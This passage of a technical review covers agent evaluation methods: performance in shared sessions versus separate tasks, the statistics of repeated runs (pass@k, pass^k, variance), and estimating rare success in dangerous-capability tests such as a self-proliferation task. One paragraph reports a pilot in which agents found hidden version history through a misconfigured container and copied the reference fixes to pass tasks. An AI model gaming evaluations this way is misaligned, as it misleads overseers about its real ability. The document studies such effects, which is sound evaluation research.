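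The researchers ordered the phone tasks so that completing one as intended never made a later one impossible, which required dropping 65 of the 160 execution tasks. An agent's mistakes could still spoil later tasks. The comparison is therefore cleaner for the coding tasks, where a bad patch did not carry over to the next task.

### Average scores and consistency

Each model did every GAIA2 task five times and every coding task three times under both designs. Each pair of figures gives the result on separate tasks first, then in a session.

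| Model | Tasks | Average success | Tasks solved in every run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Phone, search | 87.6% → 86.2% | 70.0% → 68.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | Phone, execution | 83.2% → 80.2% | 67.4% → 61.1% |
| Opus 4.6 | Coding | 51.0% → 50.2% | 44.0% → 40.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | Phone, search | 90.2% → 92.1% | 76.2% → 81.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | Phone, execution | 70.9% → 68.2% | 47.4% → 33.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | Coding | 53.8% → 53.6% | 44.5% → 36.9% |
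| DeepSeek v4 Pro | Phone, search | 81.3% → 76.0% | 58.8% → 42.5% |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | Phone, execution | 70.1% → 63.8% | 38.9% → 30.5% |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | Coding | 50.4% → 44.3% | 41.2% → 30.5% |

Averaged over the three sets of tasks, GPT-5.4 lost 0.3 percentage points, Opus 4.6 lost 1.7 and DeepSeek v4 Pro lost 5.9. DeepSeek's drop on the execution tasks could be chance, since its margin of error is 7.5 points, but its other two drops are larger than their margins.

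The share of tasks solved in every run (pass^k) fell in eight of the nine rows. On the coding tasks, GPT-5.4's average barely changed, and the share of tasks it never solved was 39.8% under both designs. But the share it solved in only one or two of three runs rose from 15.7% to 23.3%. Some loss of consistency is expected, because separate runs of a task all start from the same state, while in a shared session the agent starts the task with a history that differs from session to session.

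### Less exploration, more reuse

On the coding tasks, the models wrote 20% to 60% fewer output tokens when tasks shared a session, inspected 24% to 32% fewer files and made their first edit sooner. On the phone tasks, they began to save effort at the second task, although the harness never had to summarize the conversation. These savings don't necessarily make a session cheaper because, as *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) points out, every call to the model also carries the history of all the earlier subtasks.

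In a shared session, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 explored less without losing accuracy, probably because they already knew the project from earlier tasks. DeepSeek v4 Pro cut its effort most. It made broad edits early and changed existing test files 542 times, compared with 56 times on separate tasks. It spent about two turns per task on testing in both setups, so its extra failures probably have more to do with reduced exploration than with reduced testing. Exploring less can also hurt dependent work. In *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026), an agent with a list of its own earlier functions opened half as many files as one without it, and reused less of the project's existing code.

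On the phone tasks, agents increasingly wrote scripts and kept them for later, including the contacts script that stopped at 130 records. Froger and colleagues examined 1,574 session runs in which a script fetched records page by page. Runs succeeded 77.2% of the time when the script had a fixed limit and 86.7% of the time when it checked that it had every record. This comparison pools all models and tasks, so weaker models or harder tasks may account for part of the difference.

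In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested the same risk in a controlled experiment. Six models did two similar tasks in a row, such as scheduling two meetings. Between the tasks, the researchers sometimes changed one detail of the tool without announcing it, for example by reversing the priority scale so that 4 was the highest priority instead of 1. The tool still accepted requests in the old form without an error. When the documentation didn't explain such details, models succeeded on the second task 63% of the time if they hadn't done the first, 100% if they had and the tool was unchanged, and 23% if they had and the tool was changed.

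After gaining experience from earlier tasks, the models searched the documentation before acting in at most 6% of runs, whether or not the tool had changed. With complete documentation, success after a change fell from 46% with one earlier task to 26% with ten. With incomplete documentation, telling models to read back the stored result before finishing raised success from 23% to 69%, but took more than twice as many model calls as a task with valid experience. The experiment used small, artificial services and changed the tool in every case that tested outdated experience, so it doesn't show how often such failures occur in ordinary sessions.

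Agents can also carry a way to cheat from one task to the next. In a pilot that Froger and colleagues excluded from their results, a badly configured container let agents read the projects' hidden version history. The agents learned in the first tasks to copy the reference fixes from it, and by the third task they were solving every one. No agent did this on separate tasks, because each reset erased what it had discovered.

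### A larger context window made results worse

Froger and colleagues tested whether DeepSeek's losses came from forgetting, since the harness summarized older history whenever a conversation approached 200,000 tokens. For the coding tasks, they raised the limit to a million tokens, which kept almost the entire session, up to about 900,000 tokens, in context. Every model did worse with the higher limit. Compared with separate tasks, GPT-5.4's loss grew from 0.2 to 4.3 points, Opus 4.6's from 0.8 to 7.1 and DeepSeek's from 6.1 to 15.1.

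Lost information therefore can't be the main cause of the decline on these tasks. The full transcripts may have been especially unhelpful because much of their content described older versions of the code.

With a very small window of 32,000 tokens on the phone tasks, accuracy on separate tasks fell by 2 to 12 points. Two of the three models also wrote more in sessions than on separate tasks because they had to work out lost information again. But Opus 4.6 did better on search tasks in a session (88.4%) than separately (82.8%). The best amount of history seems to depend on the model and the task.

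### Returning to an unfinished task

In these sessions, each task ended before the next began. In *Switch-SWE*, Chang, Ma and colleagues (2026) instead had agents leave a coding task unfinished, work on four others from the same project, and then return to it. Each task had its own copy of the code, and the requests and tests for the main task were the same with and without the interruptions. Across 200 tasks and seven agents, average success was 45.7% without the interruptions and 34.2% with them.

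The researchers then added a plug-in to one harness that showed the model only the history relevant to the current task, with short notes on that task's progress. Success on interrupted tasks rose from 31.5% to 47.0% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and from 43.0% to 48.5% for GLM-5.3, which almost eliminated the gap for both. The plug-in didn't change how the code was stored, so the mixed conversation history seems to have caused most of the drop in success for these two models. Time limits may also have contributed, because an interrupted session contained much more work than an uninterrupted one but had the same limit of three continuations after a timeout.

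### Training in long sessions

Froger and colleagues also trained a smaller model, Muse Glimmer-30B, to work in sessions. They used reinforcement learning, which makes behavior more likely when it earns a higher reward. In their method, Seq-RL, the model starts from a saved session of about 100,000 tokens and continues with six phone tasks. Its reward for each task except the last is

reward = 0.85 × score on this task + 0.15 × average score on the later tasks

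The second term gives the model an incentive to leave behind useful files and a usable phone. To find out which part of the method mattered, the researchers trained other copies on the same 9,600 tasks without the saved history, without the six-task sequence, or without either. They then tested every copy on SWE-Bench Pro, although the training included no coding tasks.

| Training | Separate tasks | In a session | Gap |
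|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 45.8% | 25.6% | −20.2 |
| Single tasks | 46.3% | 24.4% | −21.9 |
| Single tasks after a saved history | 47.6% | 41.3% | −6.3 |
| Six-task sequences from a fresh start | 47.6% | 36.9% | −10.7 |
| Seq-RL (saved history and six tasks) | 48.0% | 42.0% | −6.0 |

All five versions score nearly the same on separate tasks. When tasks share a session, the best version solves 42.0% and the worst 24.4%, so standalone scores can fail to reveal a large difference in how well agents handle accumulated history.

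The saved history accounts for most of the improvement. Single-task training with it came within 0.7 points of Seq-RL, although Seq-RL's answers used 21% to 41% fewer output tokens across the three sets of tasks. Seq-RL took about 25,000 GPU hours, compared with 19,000 for single-task training with a saved history and 15,000 for ordinary single-task training. The results come from one model, and larger models may benefit less, especially those whose performance already drops little in sessions.

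### Short desktop chains

In *ChainWorld*, Siu, Sharma and colleagues (2026) joined existing desktop tasks into 347 chains of two to four tasks. They gave each agent the whole chain in one request, or revealed the tasks one at a time without resetting the desktop. GPT-5.5 completed 15% of chains when it received all the tasks at once and 31% when it received them one at a time. Opus 4.7's completion rate likewise rose from 11% to 17% and Kimi 2.5's from 5% to 10%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's stayed near zero.

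This comparison can show that presentation matters, but the two versions also differed in grading. When the tasks came one at a time, the grader checked each immediately, so later work couldn't undo a pass. When they came together, it checked everything at the end. In a sample of failed runs, agents made little or no attempt at later tasks in 15% of those where the tasks came one at a time and 1% of those where they came together.

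*ChainWorld* can't show whether chaining makes agents worse at each task, because Siu and colleagues didn't run the same tasks separately. They cite a published score for GPT-5.5 on the original benchmark, but it covers a different selection of tasks. The low share of chains completed is also weak evidence of such an effect. Within chains, GPT-5.5 passed 63% of tasks when they were given one at a time and 49% when they were given all at once. If success on each task were independent of the others, it would have completed roughly 27% and 14% of chains, close to the actual 31% and 15%.

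### Sequences built to reward memory

In other benchmarks, the agent has to use what happened earlier. *MemoryArena* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides each task among several sessions and leaves out information the agent should remember. In a travel task, for example, a new member of the group may want a hotel rated higher than Rebecca's, and the agent has to recall where Rebecca is staying. Agents completed almost none of the travel plans. In shopping tasks, Gemini 3 Flash made 76% of the individual purchases correctly but completed only 12% of the full bundles.

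These results show whether an agent can find and use earlier information, but not whether a shared session helps or hurts on ordinary tasks, because an agent starting fresh wouldn't know enough to do the later parts. Very low scores also make memory systems hard to compare. When *Harness the Memory* (2026) repeated the travel test with the small model Qwen3-8B, every system scored between 2.6% and 4.0%, even with partial credit.

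Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, do include a fresh-start comparison. In one of their six domains, an agent answers 40 questions about a database with obscure table names and inconsistent price formats. It earns more by using fewer queries, so it benefits from remembering how the database works. They measure what experience adds as a share of the possible improvement:

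normalized gain = (score with history − score without) ÷ (maximum score − score without)

An agent that scores 0.40 without its history and 0.55 with it, out of a maximum of 1, has a normalized gain of 25%, because it gained 0.15 of a possible 0.60. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest gain, 25.4%, with its full conversation kept. The evidence is mixed for Asawa and colleagues' conclusion that simply keeping the conversation works better than dedicated memory systems. GPT-5.4 gained 20.1% with its full conversation and 20.2% with a memory system called Mem0.

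Asawa and colleagues use the same subtraction as Froger and colleagues, but on tasks designed to test whether an agent can learn when there is something to learn. They rule out chains of existing benchmark tasks because a strong model could solve those without learning anything from the session. A gain on tasks designed this way doesn't imply a gain in an ordinary session. GPT-5.4's average on ordinary coding tasks barely changed, but it may still have learned something, because useful knowledge of the project may have offset the harm from a long history.

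## How many tasks and repeated runs does a reliable score need?

Several of the score gaps between sessions and separate tasks were only a few percentage points, as are many gaps between models on leaderboards. A gap that small may disappear if evaluators run the same agents again or choose different tasks. Evaluators can repeat runs to see how much of the gap is due to chance, but they need more tasks to find out whether it would hold on other work.

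### Luck in the runs and the choice of tasks

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes two runs of the model Qwen3-32B on the same bug in Django, a web framework. Both runs used temperature zero, a setting meant to remove randomness from the model's choice of words, and both began with the same 93 tokens. One run then looked in a single file, put its patch in the wrong place and failed, while the other searched the whole folder and succeeded. The researchers also ran three open models in two harnesses on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, ten times in each configuration. The best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the configuration.

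Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, show how this variation combines with the choice of tasks. Suppose an agent attempts M tasks N times each, and the tasks are a random sample of the work that interests the evaluators. If ρ is the agent's true success rate on a task, the variance of its average score is

variance = V ÷ M + W ÷ (M × N)

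V is the variance of ρ from task to task. W is the average of ρ × (1 − ρ), which is largest when single runs are hardest to predict. Adding tasks shrinks both terms, but adding runs shrinks only the term with W. Even with unlimited runs, an uncertainty of V ÷ M remains unless the evaluators care only about these particular tasks.

Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with 20 runs each. The average score was 48%, with a standard error (the typical size of the error in an estimate) of 7.3 percentage points. Treating the 400 outcomes as 400 different tasks would give a standard error of 2.5 points, which is far too small.

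### Three ways to average 50%

V and W always add up to the average score times one minus the average score, or 0.25 for an agent that scores 50%. The split between them varies by agent. The table shows the standard error, in percentage points, for three agents that each average 50% on 100 tasks.

| True success rates | 1 run per task | 10 runs per task | Unlimited runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% on every task | 5.0 | 1.6 | 0 |
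| Spread evenly from 0% to 100% | 5.0 | 3.2 | 2.9 |
| 100% on half the tasks, 0% on the other half | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

Telling these agents apart takes more than one run of each task, but extra runs soon add little precision to the average score. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) calculates that if the tasks' success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, two runs per task cut the variance of the average by a third compared with one run, and four cut it by half, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two-thirds.

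Real agents lie between the extremes. In METR's six runs per task, GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, never solved about a third, and sometimes solved the rest. If it had a 50% chance on each task, only about 3% of them would have come out the same way all six times. Six successes don't prove perfect reliability, because an agent that solves a task 90% of the time would still succeed six times in a row about half the time.

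Newer results also vary by agent. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), GPT-6 Astra attempted 50 desktop tasks five times each. It solved 42 every time, two in four runs, and six never. Its average was 87%, but an agent with an 87% chance on every task would have solved only about 25 of them in all five runs. GLM-5.1 was less consistent in *AgentLens* (2026), a test of coding agents. Over five runs, it passed 15 of 32 scenarios every time, failed one every time, and had mixed results on the other 16. Yet its overall score had a standard deviation of less than one point out of 100, so an overall score can be stable even when results on many tasks vary.

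### Solving a task once and solving it every time

Evaluators describe this difference with pass@k (at least one success in k attempts) and pass^k (success in all k). If an agent has c successes in N runs of a task, the unbiased estimates are

pass@k = 1 − C(N − c, k) ÷ C(N, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) ÷ C(N, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b runs from a. Milletarì and Kundu credit the pass@k estimate to Chen and colleagues' 2021 paper on code-writing models, and pass^k to Yao and colleagues' 2024 benchmark, tau-bench, in which agents serve simulated customers.

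Suppose an agent gets the library's reservations task right in 14 of 20 runs. There are 1,140 possible sets of three runs. Twenty of these sets contain only failures, so pass@3 is 1 − 20 ÷ 1,140, or 98.2%. Another 364 contain only successes, so pass^3 is 364 ÷ 1,140, or 31.9%. Cubing the 70% success rate gives 34.3%, which is slightly too high on average because it can count the same successful run more than once.

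Evaluators have to calculate pass@k and pass^k for each task before averaging. An agent with a 50% chance of solving each task has a pass@5 of 97% and a pass^5 of 3%. If it always solves half the tasks and never solves the others, both figures are 50%. Estimates are rough when there are few runs per task, and Hariri, Samandar and colleagues argue in *Don't Pass@k* that rankings based on pass@k are often unstable in that case. They recommend instead estimating each model's success rate with a range of plausible values.

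In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran 18 models on Thinkingbox, the largest repeated test here. Its 507 tasks include changing hotel bookings, updating insurance claims and giving employees access to software. Each model attempted every task 20 times, and a run passed only if it left the right records in the database and changed nothing else.

| Model | Average success | Tasks solved at least once in 20 runs | Tasks solved in all 20 runs |
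|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 79.1% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 91.1% | 25.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 71.0% | 45.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 93.9% | 13.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 89.3% | 7.5% |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3 have nearly the same average score, but Astra solved 231 tasks in every run and Kimi K3 only 68. Kimi K3 solved more tasks at least once, 476 to Astra's 360. A company that lets an agent issue refunds unsupervised would prefer Astra's record, while Kimi K3's would suit a company that can check each result and start again from a clean state.

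Thinkingbox restores the database before every attempt. Many companies can't do that, and in real use a failed attempt may already have refunded the wrong order. Failures can also be hard to notice. In 81% of the failed runs that Li and colleagues examined, the agent had used a tool that changes records and then ended the conversation normally.

Some of the inconsistency comes from outside the agent. A small language model plays the customer and words its replies differently each time, and technical errors count as failures. If 1% of runs failed for technical reasons, an otherwise perfect agent would fail at least one of 20 runs on about 18% of tasks.

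Lee (2026), in *Capable but Unreliable*, found a similar gap among 22 models on Toolathlon, a benchmark of 108 tasks in everyday and professional software. Lee compared three runs for each pairing of a model with a task. At least one run succeeded in 35% of pairings, and all three succeeded in 12.5%. This gap is not comparable with the ones in Thinkingbox, because more runs give an agent more chances both to succeed at least once and to fail at least once.

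### Comparing two agents

Repeats are more useful for comparing two agents on the same tasks than for estimating one agent's score. As in Froger and colleagues' comparison of sessions with separate tasks, much of the effect of task difficulty cancels when evaluators subtract one score from the other:

variance of the difference = D ÷ M + (W₁ + W₂) ÷ (M × N)

D is the variance across tasks of the difference between the two agents' success rates. W₁ and W₂ are the two agents' values of W. If the same tasks are hard for both agents, D is small and most of the uncertainty comes from random variation between runs, which repeating each task can reduce.

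Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that this is the usual case. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, evaluators who compare two models' separate scores can detect only differences of about 11 percentage points or more. Comparing the models problem by problem lowers that minimum to 8 points, and averaging over repeated runs as well lowers it to between 2 and 4.

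Detecting small differences still requires many runs. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, with typical variation on SWE-bench Verified, an 80% chance of detecting a real two-point improvement requires about nine runs of each agent over all 500 tasks. A one-point improvement requires about 36. The calculation leaves out D, so it only helps establish which agent is better on those 500 tasks.

### What a fixed budget buys

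Suppose evaluators can afford 1,200 attempts at short tasks, and one run of a twelve-task project costs as much as twelve of them. Suppose also that success rates are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, both for short tasks and for completing whole projects. The formula for a single agent then gives these standard errors:

| How the evaluators spend the budget | What the score estimates | Standard error (points) |
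|---|---|---|
| 1,200 short tasks, 1 run each | Average success on short tasks | 1.4 |
| 120 short tasks, 10 runs each | Average success on short tasks, with a measure of consistency | 2.9 |
| 20 short tasks, 60 runs each | Average success on short tasks, with a detailed record of each | 6.6 |
| 100 projects, 1 run each | Average chance of completing a project | 5.0 |
| 10 projects, 10 runs each | Average chance of completing a project, with a measure of consistency | 10.0 |

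Using many short tasks gives the most precise average score, but that score may measure the wrong ability. A customer who needs finished projects learns more from 100 project runs, even with a standard error of 5 points, than from a precise score on isolated tasks.

The table leaves out the work of building tasks. Repeating a task takes only computing time, but a new project also needs a working environment and a reliable grader, so long benchmarks tend to be small. *SWE-Milestone* draws on seven software projects. With the same even spread, seven projects would leave a standard error of 11 points on the average chance of completing a project, however many times the agent repeated them. *AGIBenchmark* (2026) has 24 tasks and runs each once per condition. One task moves its score by 4.2 points, and the results can't show how much of a difference between agents is luck.

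Once the tasks are fixed, evaluators can save money by repeating only those with unpredictable results. In *JustRUA* (2026), a study of robot agents, researchers used eight earlier rounds to identify the 23 of 42 tasks whose results varied most. They ran those tasks four times each and the other 19 once. These 111 runs gave a steadier overall score than 126 runs spread evenly across all the tasks. Without earlier results, evaluators can use the method in *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026), which runs every task a few times and then allocates the remaining runs. In either case, averaging each task's runs before averaging across tasks keeps the unpredictable tasks from counting too heavily.

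Running only part of a benchmark risks ranking two agents differently than the full benchmark would. In *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, Huang (2026) replayed completed results to find how many tasks are needed to predict which of two agents the full benchmark would rank higher. The method had to make the wrong decision at most 5% of the time and leave at most a quarter of comparisons undecided. It needed 15% of the tasks in AppWorld (a benchmark of everyday apps), 25% in tau-bench and 90% in SWE-bench Verified. In the smaller SWE-bench Lite, even 95% wasn't enough. These percentages depend on which agents Huang compared, and agreement with the full benchmark doesn't guarantee the same ranking on new tasks.

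High reliability is particularly hard to measure. METR doesn't publish a 99% time horizon because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken ones could distort the result. An agent with a true success rate of 99% would fail on average once in 100 runs, so wrongly grading a single success as a failure would double the apparent failure rate.

### Why stages of one run are not separate observations

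If each run of the library project continues after every failure, a hundred runs produce 1,200 task outcomes. These outcomes contain less information than 1,200 independent attempts, because the tasks in one run share the same code, conversation and interpretation of the request. For example, login, borrowing and fines may all fail if the agent misunderstands how the library numbers its members.

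If r is the average correlation between the outcomes of two stages in the same run, the number of independent observations that would be equally informative is

runs × stages ÷ (1 + (stages − 1) × r)

If the outcomes of stages within a run have a correlation of 0.3, the 1,200 outcomes from 100 runs are worth about 280 independent ones. If each stage also succeeds half the time, the standard error of the average stage score is 3.0 percentage points, rather than the 1.4 it would be if all the outcomes were independent. With a correlation of 1, each run counts as one observation. All 100 runs involve the same library, so they don't show how the agent would do on another project.

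The same problem arises when a test asks several questions about one text. Miller found that accounting for shared passages raised the standard error on DROP, one such reading test, from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

An agent's steps within a run are also related. In the Toolathlon runs, Lee looked for calls to tools that most successful runs on the task didn't use. After one such call, the next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be another. Lee concludes that agents gradually drift away from workable solutions. A run already in trouble may also need unusual tools, but the steps are not independent under either explanation.

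Evaluators can account for these links by resampling whole runs instead of single stages when they calculate a margin of error. For *ChainSWE*, this means resampling its 100 chains rather than its 304 bugs. If several chains come from the same software project and tend to succeed or fail together, it is safer to resample whole projects.

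## How can success be estimated when an agent almost never succeeds?

An agent that fails a long task in all 40 attempts has a measured success rate of zero, but its true rate could still be several percent. This difference matters most in tests for dangerous abilities, where a developer may want to know whether an agent could succeed even once in thousands of attempts.

### What a row of failures proves

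If an agent's true success rate is p and its runs are independent, the chance that n runs all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance is 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Runs, all failed | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 40 | 7% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

For more than about 30 runs, the bound is close to 3 divided by the number of runs, so lowering it tenfold takes about ten times as many runs.

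Showing that an agent succeeds less than once in a thousand runs takes 2,995 runs without a success. With the three-hour limit of *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0*, those runs could take about 9,000 hours, or just over a year on one machine. Measuring a rate of one in a thousand with a standard error of a third of that rate takes even more runs, about 9,000. Evaluators can finish sooner by spreading the runs over many machines, but they still have to pay for all the machine time.

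### Starting the agent at each stage

*Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (Phuong et al., 2024) introduced the milestone method, which estimates the rate of a rare success from the rates of several more common ones. Evaluators divide the task into ordered stages and prepare a starting state for each, with all earlier work complete. They run the agent several times from each state and multiply the stage success rates. The milestone method uses this product in place of measured success on the whole task, whereas the horizon residual compares the two.

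The gain in precision can be large. Suppose a task has four stages and the agent passes each one 10% of the time, so it completes one run in 10,000. With 100 runs of each stage, the product of the four estimated pass rates has a standard error of about 64% of the true value. Matching that precision would take about 24,000 full runs. *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) proves that for a given number of samples per stage, the product never has a higher variance than an estimate from the same number of full runs. The proof uses an approximate formula for the variance of a product, but the exact formula leads to the same result.

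Stage tests can also give early warning of an ability that full runs may miss. An agent that passes each of four stages in three runs out of ten has an estimated 0.8% chance of completing the whole task. At that rate, there is a 72% chance that forty full runs would all fail.

If the agent never passes one of the stages, the simple product is zero, which is too confident after a few runs. Phuong and colleagues therefore start from a uniform prior for each stage, which treats every success rate from 0% to 100% as equally plausible before the test. After s successes and f failures, the expected rate is

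(s + 1) ÷ (s + f + 2)

Ten failures lower the estimated success rate from 50% to 8.3%. The method multiplies the uncertain rates of all the stages to get a range of plausible success rates for the full task. It then reports an upper bound that the true rate has a 97.5% chance of being below.

### Forty failures and a bound of one in 2,700

One of the tasks, "Implement paper", belongs to a set on self-proliferation, which includes abilities such as setting up infrastructure and acquiring resources. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) summarize the results in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*. The task had four stages. Phuong and colleagues ran Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra ten times each from the start of every stage, and each model failed all forty of its runs. The reported upper bound on the probability of success in one complete run was below one in 2,700.

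If an agent failed all 40 attempts at the full task, the upper bound on its success rate would be 8.8% at the same 97.5% confidence level. Lowering that bound to one in 2,700 would take about 10,000 attempts, all failures. A comparison of bounds for this record shows that the tighter bound comes from assumptions about how the stages combine.

| Evidence | Assumptions | 97.5% upper bound for one full run |
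|---|---|---|
| None | One task, uniform prior | 97.5% |
| None | Four independent stages, uniform priors | 34% |
| Forty stage failures | Success at different stages may go together | 8.8% |
| Forty stage failures | Four independent stages, uniform priors | Below 1 in 2,700 |
| Forty stage failures | Four independent stages, no priors | 1 in 16,600 |

Dividing the task into four lowers the bound from 97.5% to 34% before anyone has run the agent. But the priors are not the main reason the final figure is low, since the calculation without them gives an even lower one. The highest full success rate at which forty failures would still occur 2.5% of the time comes from a success rate of 8.8% at every stage, which gives 0.088⁴, or about one in 16,600.

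Nearly all the strength comes from multiplying the stage success rates, which is justified only if success at one stage doesn't make success at the next more likely than the separate tests suggest. Suppose the agent chooses a good approach in 8.8% of runs and then passes every stage, and otherwise passes none. A test of any single stage would also succeed 8.8% of the time, so forty failures would be as likely as before. Yet the agent would complete 8.8% of full runs, not one in 16,600. If the stages can be linked in this way, forty stage failures are no stronger evidence of a low success rate than forty failed full runs.

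The bound also depends on how finely the evaluators divide the task. If they had used eight stages with five runs each, the calculation without priors would have given a bound of about one in 276 million from the same forty failures, even though the agent's ability and the total number of runs would have been unchanged.

### Counting a person's help

When an agent can't get past a stage, Phuong and colleagues use another method called expert best-of-N. At each step, the model proposes N actions, which the evaluators sort from most to least probable according to the model. A human expert reads down the list and picks the first action that seems to make progress. The agent carries it out, and the process repeats until the task is finished or the run reaches its limit.

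The expert's choices are then converted into a probability. Choosing the action in position i counts as log₂(i(i + 1)) bits of help, which multiplies the estimated success rate by

1 ÷ (i(i + 1))

The factor is 1/2 for the first action on the list, 1/6 for the second and 1/12 for the third. Over an endless list, the factors add up to 1, so they can serve as a prior for where the useful action will be. If the expert picks the first action on the list, then the second, then the first in a three-step task, the estimate is 1/2 × 1/6 × 1/2, or about 4%.

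The method can reveal abilities that ordinary runs would almost never show, and it doesn't require evaluators to define stages. But an expert must read many proposals at every step, and the conversion into a probability is faulty because the factor for each step is at most 1/2, even if all N actions are good. An agent that never needed correction would therefore get an estimate of at most 1 in 1,024 on a ten-step task.

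Højmark and colleagues use importance sampling to explain the fault. This technique draws samples from a process in which the rare event is more common, then weights each sample to correct for the change. The correct weight is an action's probability under the original process divided by its probability under the new one, and the action's position on a list doesn't determine that ratio.

They also argue that no other formula could convert the bits into a success rate. Adding a trivial step to an easy task, such as printing "hello world", requires at least one more bit of help but hardly changes the agent's chance of success. With enough of these steps, the easy task needs as many bits as a hard one, but the agent is still much more likely to succeed at the easy task.

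### Testing both methods against measured success

To check the methods, Højmark and colleagues used ten tasks on which agents succeed often enough to measure. Some came from GAIA, and all involved steps that build on earlier results, such as following a trail of puzzles through a set of folders. They used GPT-4o for most tasks and GPT-3.5 for the easier ones. They ran each task 100 times from start to finish and each stage 100 times from a prepared state. They started later stages from randomly chosen successful runs of the previous stage, whereas Phuong and colleagues prepared them with human-written solutions.

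For the full runs, a strict grader required the right answer at every stage, in order, while an outcome grader checked only the final answer. The expert method used three runs per task, with 16 proposed actions at each step.

| Task | Correct final answer | Every stage correct, in order | Milestone estimate | Expert estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling a number repeatedly | 96% | 96% | 95.2% | 0.4% |
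| Calculating volumes of freon | 91% | 58% | 55.6% | 0.2% |
| Following puzzles through folders | 79% | 46% | 39.2% | 0.4% |
| Debugging a script | 40% | 30% | 36.4% | 5.0% |
| Modifying a program twice | 3% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| Average of all ten tasks | 58.2% | 46.1% | 44.4% | 3.0% |

The milestone method predicted strict success well. Only one of the ten measured rates fell outside the 97.5% interval around its estimate. When only the final answer mattered, seven fell outside, all above the interval. Some of those misses were small enough to be chance, such as a measured rate of 76% in one task where the top of the interval was 75.3%. But the measured rate was 26 percentage points above the interval in the freon task and 31 points above it in the folder task.

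The two kinds of grading give different results because an agent can succeed without following the expected steps. In the freon task, a third of the runs reached the correct final answer without submitting every intermediate answer correctly and in order. Multiplying the stage success rates leaves out these successes, because it counts only the sequence the evaluators specified and not runs where the agent reorders the work, skips a step or solves the problem differently. The researchers had chosen tasks with a natural order, which favored the method. They expect a larger bias in work such as debugging a big project, where an agent could reasonably start with any of several faults.

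The expert estimates were far too low on every task and had little connection with the measured rates. The doubling task, which has eight stages, shows why. The chance of a perfect first choice at every stage is (1/2)⁸, or 0.4%. That was the reported estimate, but the agent completed the task 96% of the time. The researchers also left out expert-guided runs that failed, which slightly raised the average estimate in the table.

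This experiment provides little evidence about truly rare success. Nine of the ten tasks had outcome success rates of at least 25%, because measuring much lower rates would have been expensive. The exception was the task of modifying a program twice, where the milestone estimate was about thirty times too low. Three of 100 full runs succeeded on that task, so the true rate could be from about 0.6% to 8.5%. Even the low end is twice the method's upper limit of 0.3%.

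### What stage tests can certify

The bound of one in 2,700 applies to one complete run. A deployed agent may try many times, and its chance of eventually succeeding depends on what it loses when it fails. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues work out what a record of only failures, which they call a clean sheet, can certify about a campaign of B attempts, where an attempt is one try at one stage.

Suppose there are k stages and the agent passes each with a small probability p. If every failure sends it back to the beginning, it has to pass all the stages in a row, and its chance of finishing within B attempts is roughly

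B × pᵏ

If it keeps every stage it has completed, a failure costs only one attempt, and the chance is roughly

(B × p)ᵏ ÷ k!

The second formula grows far faster with B. With four stages and a rate of 8.8% per stage, an agent that starts over after each failure has about a 0.5% chance of finishing within 100 attempts, while one that keeps its completed stages has a 98% chance. The 98% figure comes from an exact calculation because the second formula no longer holds at that point. Agents that save their work in files are often closer to the case where completed stages are kept.

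Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues use this model to find how many attempts the "Implement paper" record can cover if the chance of completing the task stays below 1%, at 97.5% confidence. If failures erase all progress, a short formula covers 169 attempts, and a computer-assisted proof extends this to 185. If the agent keeps completed stages, the record covers only ten attempts. Counted in complete runs from the beginning, it covers 166.

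The same calculation for other clean sheets shows how differently extra testing pays off:

| Stages | Failed runs per stage | Attempts covered if failure erases all progress | Attempts covered if completed stages are kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 15 | 6 |
| 4 | 10 | 169 | 10 |
| 4 | 20 | 2,427 | 19 |
| 4 | 40 | 37,061 | 37 |
| 6 | 10 | 222,455 | 31 |

Testing stages loses most of its advantage if the agent keeps its progress after a failure, because doubling the number of stage tests then only roughly doubles the number of attempts covered. For a four-stage task, certifying a risk of at most one in 10,000 over a million attempts would require about 1,200 failed stage runs if every failure erased all progress, but about 16 million if completed stages persisted.

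These certificates hold for every possible set of stage success rates. The bound reported by Phuong and colleagues is a different kind of statement, because it gives the range that is plausible under a chosen prior. But the certificates have conditions of their own:

- The agent can't skip a stage or reach the goal by another route, and a failure erases exactly as much progress as the model specifies.
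- Every attempt counts toward the limit of B.
- Whatever has happened so far, the agent's chance of passing its next stage is no higher than its chance in the stage tests. This has to hold even when the agent has a memory or a user helps it.

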